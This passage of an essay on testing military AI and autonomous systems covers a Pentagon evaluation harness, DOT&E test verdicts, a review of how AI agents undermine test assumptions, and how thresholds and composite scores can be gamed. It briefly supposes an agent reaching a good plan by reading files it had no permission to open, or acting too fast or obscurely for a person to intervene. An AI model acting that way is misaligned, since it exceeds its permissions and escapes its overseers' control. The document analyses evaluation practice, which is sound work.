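In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, asked for proposals by 24 March for a system that might fill part of this gap. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, describes it as a "harness" into which evaluators could plug any company's AI. It would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same work, recording workload and usability as well as mission performance. It would also simulate failing networks, attack the AI with hostile prompts, and establish what counts as a good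 score.

Evaluators need the three-way comparison to calculate team gain, and it would be a clear advance on testing the AI by itself. But it would be slow, because reliably telling a success rate of 85% from one of 80% takes about 900 trials for each option being compared. Software can run 900 trials overnight, but a person taking 20 minutes per trial would need 300 hours. The Defense Innovation Unit wants to assess new models continuously as companies release them. Evaluators could reuse the results for people working alone, but they would have to repeat the team trials whenever a new model made different mistakes.

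The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. Without them, two programme offices can both report that their AI passed even though they applied quite different standards.

### What the operational testers reported

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on how equipment performs in tests with military users. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers programs ranging from torpedoes to the Army's pay system, and its main verdicts are the traditional ones.

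| Verdict | Systems judged in fiscal 2025 | Systems that passed | Share that passed in the previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 11 | 4 (36%) | 53% |
| Operationally suitable | 13 | 3 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 (50%) | 30% |

With so few systems, chance could explain much of the change from earlier years, so the reasons systems fell short are more useful. The ten that were not fully suitable had problems with the reliability and availability of their hardware and software, with safety, and with training. Breakdowns are still a common reason equipment falls short, so an army would be wrong to stop counting them.

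DOT&E applies the same verdicts to unmanned systems. In 2022, testers found a Navy boat fitted with minesweeping equipment not operationally suitable, and the verdict was unchanged in the 2025 report. In the meantime, the Navy had approved full-rate production of the boat with a different payload, for hunting mines. The report's entry gives no separate figures for robustness, flexibility or predictability. According to the entry, the Navy doesn't intend to evaluate how well the ship that carries the boat, together with its mine-clearing equipment, would survive a cyber attack.

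To test autonomous systems, DOT&E asks for a credible synthetic range, where testers could run a system's real software and hardware against simulated surroundings, and for test environments in which several unmanned systems can operate together. It also says the Pentagon needs people with more expertise in software and data analysis to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to measure workload, fatigue and frustration. The guidebook says that evaluating a human-machine team takes more than questionnaires. Both points hold, because questionnaires are better for measuring workload than reliance on the machine.

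### A smaller role for the independent testers

A directive of May 2025 reorganised DOT&E. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, describes the directive's aims as more agility, less bureaucratic friction and a focus on the office's core legal duties. DOT&E now plans to study what expertise the Pentagon's test organisations lack after recent workforce cuts. It also wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests.

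Combining the tests is useful because engineers can fix a fault much more cheaply before production starts. But a contractor has an interest in choosing conditions that suit its product, so if it and the independent testers have to use the same trials, it matters a good deal who picks the routes, the weather and the jamming. The guidebook also warns that vendors may refuse to share key data with government evaluators.

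DOT&E also reviewed its list of systems under oversight, which stood at 173 in September 2025, and removed some. One of these was the Mk 48 torpedo, which uses its own sensors to detect, classify and intercept a target. The Navy fired 30 of them in two exercises in May 2025, partly to test new software. DOT&E removed the torpedo from oversight for operational testing in July, so it did not evaluate the results. The Navy still has the data, but no independent body will evaluate it.

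### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

Both the guidebook and DOT&E draw on methods that testers developed largely for equipment that does not change between testing and use in war. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices, from tests of single components to monitoring in service, and identified eight assumptions behind such methods. They sort the assumptions into four groups and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

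| Group | Assumption | How an AI agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can mark out the range of possible behaviour | It finds its own way to a goal |
| Specifiability | Testers know what the inputs will be | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | Connections to other systems are fixed | It picks up new tools, or someone adds further agents after certification |
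| Stability | Behaviour is repeatable | A small early difference alters every later step |
| Stability | Test results stay valid | Its memory changes although nobody has updated the software |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Its goal shifts under the pressure of operations |
| Composability | Results for the parts hold for the whole | Agents that each give a valid answer contradict one another |
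| Supervisability | A person can oversee it | It acts too fast, or too obscurely, for her to step in |

Suppose a planning agent has produced 200 good resupply plans in tests. The claim is that its plans are safe to follow, and the 200 plans are the evidence. The argument connecting them is that the agent in service is the same one, with the same sources, doing similar work. If it has since begun to consult a new database, the evidence is still true, but the argument no longer holds. Richard and colleagues see this as the main weakness. A programme can meet every test requirement and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

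They conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims about a whole agentic system, but that four narrower kinds of claim are possible, though these also depend on methods that are still maturing. Testers could show that the agent works within a bounded mission, such as planning road deliveries in one region. They could judge the whole sequence of its actions, which would catch an agent that reached a good plan by reading files it had no permission to open. They could verify limits that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on any order that an officer has not approved. They could also measure how much its results vary from run to run.

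The review does not assess supervisability. Richard and colleagues explain that it is a property of the operator and the system together, so measuring it requires experiments with people, which were not among the practices they reviewed. Measuring it also depends on stability, because nobody can judge whether an officer relies too much on an agent without knowing how often the agent is right.

That order of work is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap, because militaries often promise human oversight as the safeguard when they buy such systems. Researchers can measure reliance when they control the machine's errors, as experiments like the one by Mercado and colleagues show. They can't yet say what happens when the error rate changes gradually over months and the officer's habits are slower to adjust.

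### Fixed thresholds and changing missions

A fixed threshold makes it easy to see when a system has fallen short. The Navy required an infrared sensor pod for its F/A-18 fighters to run for an average of 40 hours between failures. DOT&E reports that it averaged four hours in tests, and 12 after two software updates. Assuming a constant failure rate, a pod that averages 12 hours between failures has about an 85% chance of getting through a two-hour flight without one, compared with 95% for a pod that averages 40. The pod went into full-rate production in June 2025. That may have been sensible, because officials also have to weigh need, cost and schedule. But the requirement stayed at 40 hours, so anyone can see the shortfall the Navy accepted. If the programme had been able to change the threshold after the test, it could have chosen ten hours and reported that the pod had passed.

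*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices talk to testers and operators from early on and keep adjusting the key measures as the design and the mission change. It recommends this because a system's technical scores may not reflect how well it does in operations.

*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an example Wallin gave when the report came out. A DARPA program for air combat easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the researchers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off, many of the novel manoeuvres they had been excited about made the pilots do so. The number of simulated wins was a poor guide to how useful the program would be with a pilot on board. A better measure would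 have included how long pilots were willing to leave it on.

The speed of AI updates is another argument for flexibility. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's AI centre, told the same audience that updates may come within hours or days, and that in wartime some testing might have to take place in the units themselves. According to DVIDS's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, the Army's test command now aims to brief its first results within seven days of an event and publish a full evaluation within 60. That is quick for an army, but software updated daily could change seven times before the first briefing. Shanahan also worried that the race with China would lead the Pentagon to cut testing short, and loose rules about measures would make that easier.

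The two positions are partly compatible. Suppose the army requires the water truck to complete 90% of its deliveries when there is no jamming and later, expecting a different enemy, also requires 70% under jamming. If testers keep running some missions without jamming, they can still tell whether new software has made the truck perform worse in those conditions. The army should also set the new threshold before anyone sees the results, and preferably have someone outside the programme approve it. The directive on autonomous weapons already works a little like this, since programmers may change the software but testers must confirm after each change that the safety features still work.

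The remaining disagreement is about who bears the risk of a bad measure. Soldiers may get a truck that passes an obsolete test if the threshold is fixed, or one that passed only because somebody lowered the threshold if it can be revised. For safety limits, such as the rate of shots at friendly aircraft, the second risk seems worse to me, so those limits should be the hardest to change.

### One score for everything

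Officials who face a dozen measures may want to combine them into one. The table shows how this could work for two invented trucks.

| Measure | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed without jamming | 95% | 70% |
| Deliveries completed under jamming | 30% | 70% |
| Availability | 85% | 70% |
| Simple average | 70 | 70 |
| Average with jamming counted twice | 60 | 70 |
| Average with unjammed deliveries counted twice | 76 | 70 |

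The simple average makes the trucks look equal, although Truck A would perform very badly in a war with heavy jamming and would be the better choice in one without it. Changing the weights can put either truck ahead. No set of weights is neutral, because the right ones depend on which war the army expects.

A composite score can be reasonable if the separate figures appear next to the total. The army can buy only so many trucks, so someone has to trade these qualities off anyway, and published weights let others see how. But a composite score handles rare disasters badly, which is why Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of theirs.

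The score also affects what companies build. Suppose the maker of Truck A will win the contract if it raises its simple average. Availability is probably the cheapest part to improve, since the maker can keep mechanics and spare parts beside the test track. If availability rises to 97% and unjammed deliveries to 98%, the maker wins with an average of 73, up from 70, even though deliveries under jamming, already the truck's weakness, fall to 24%.

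Setting a minimum for each measure would prevent this. If every figure had to reach 60%, Truck A would fail however many mechanics it had. But makers can still design for the test. A maker that has reached 61% under jamming gains nothing by improving further, and if it knows which jammer the testers own, it can tune the truck to resist that one. Testers can keep some conditions secret and change them between rounds, as DARPA did with the off-road courses, although this makes results from different rounds harder to compare.

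DOT&E gives separate verdicts on effectiveness and suitability, so a system can't make up for being unsuitable by being effective. But each verdict is still a summary. A commander who reads only that the minesweeping boat is "not operationally suitable" would need the figures behind the verdict to tell whether it breaks down too often or its crews need better training.
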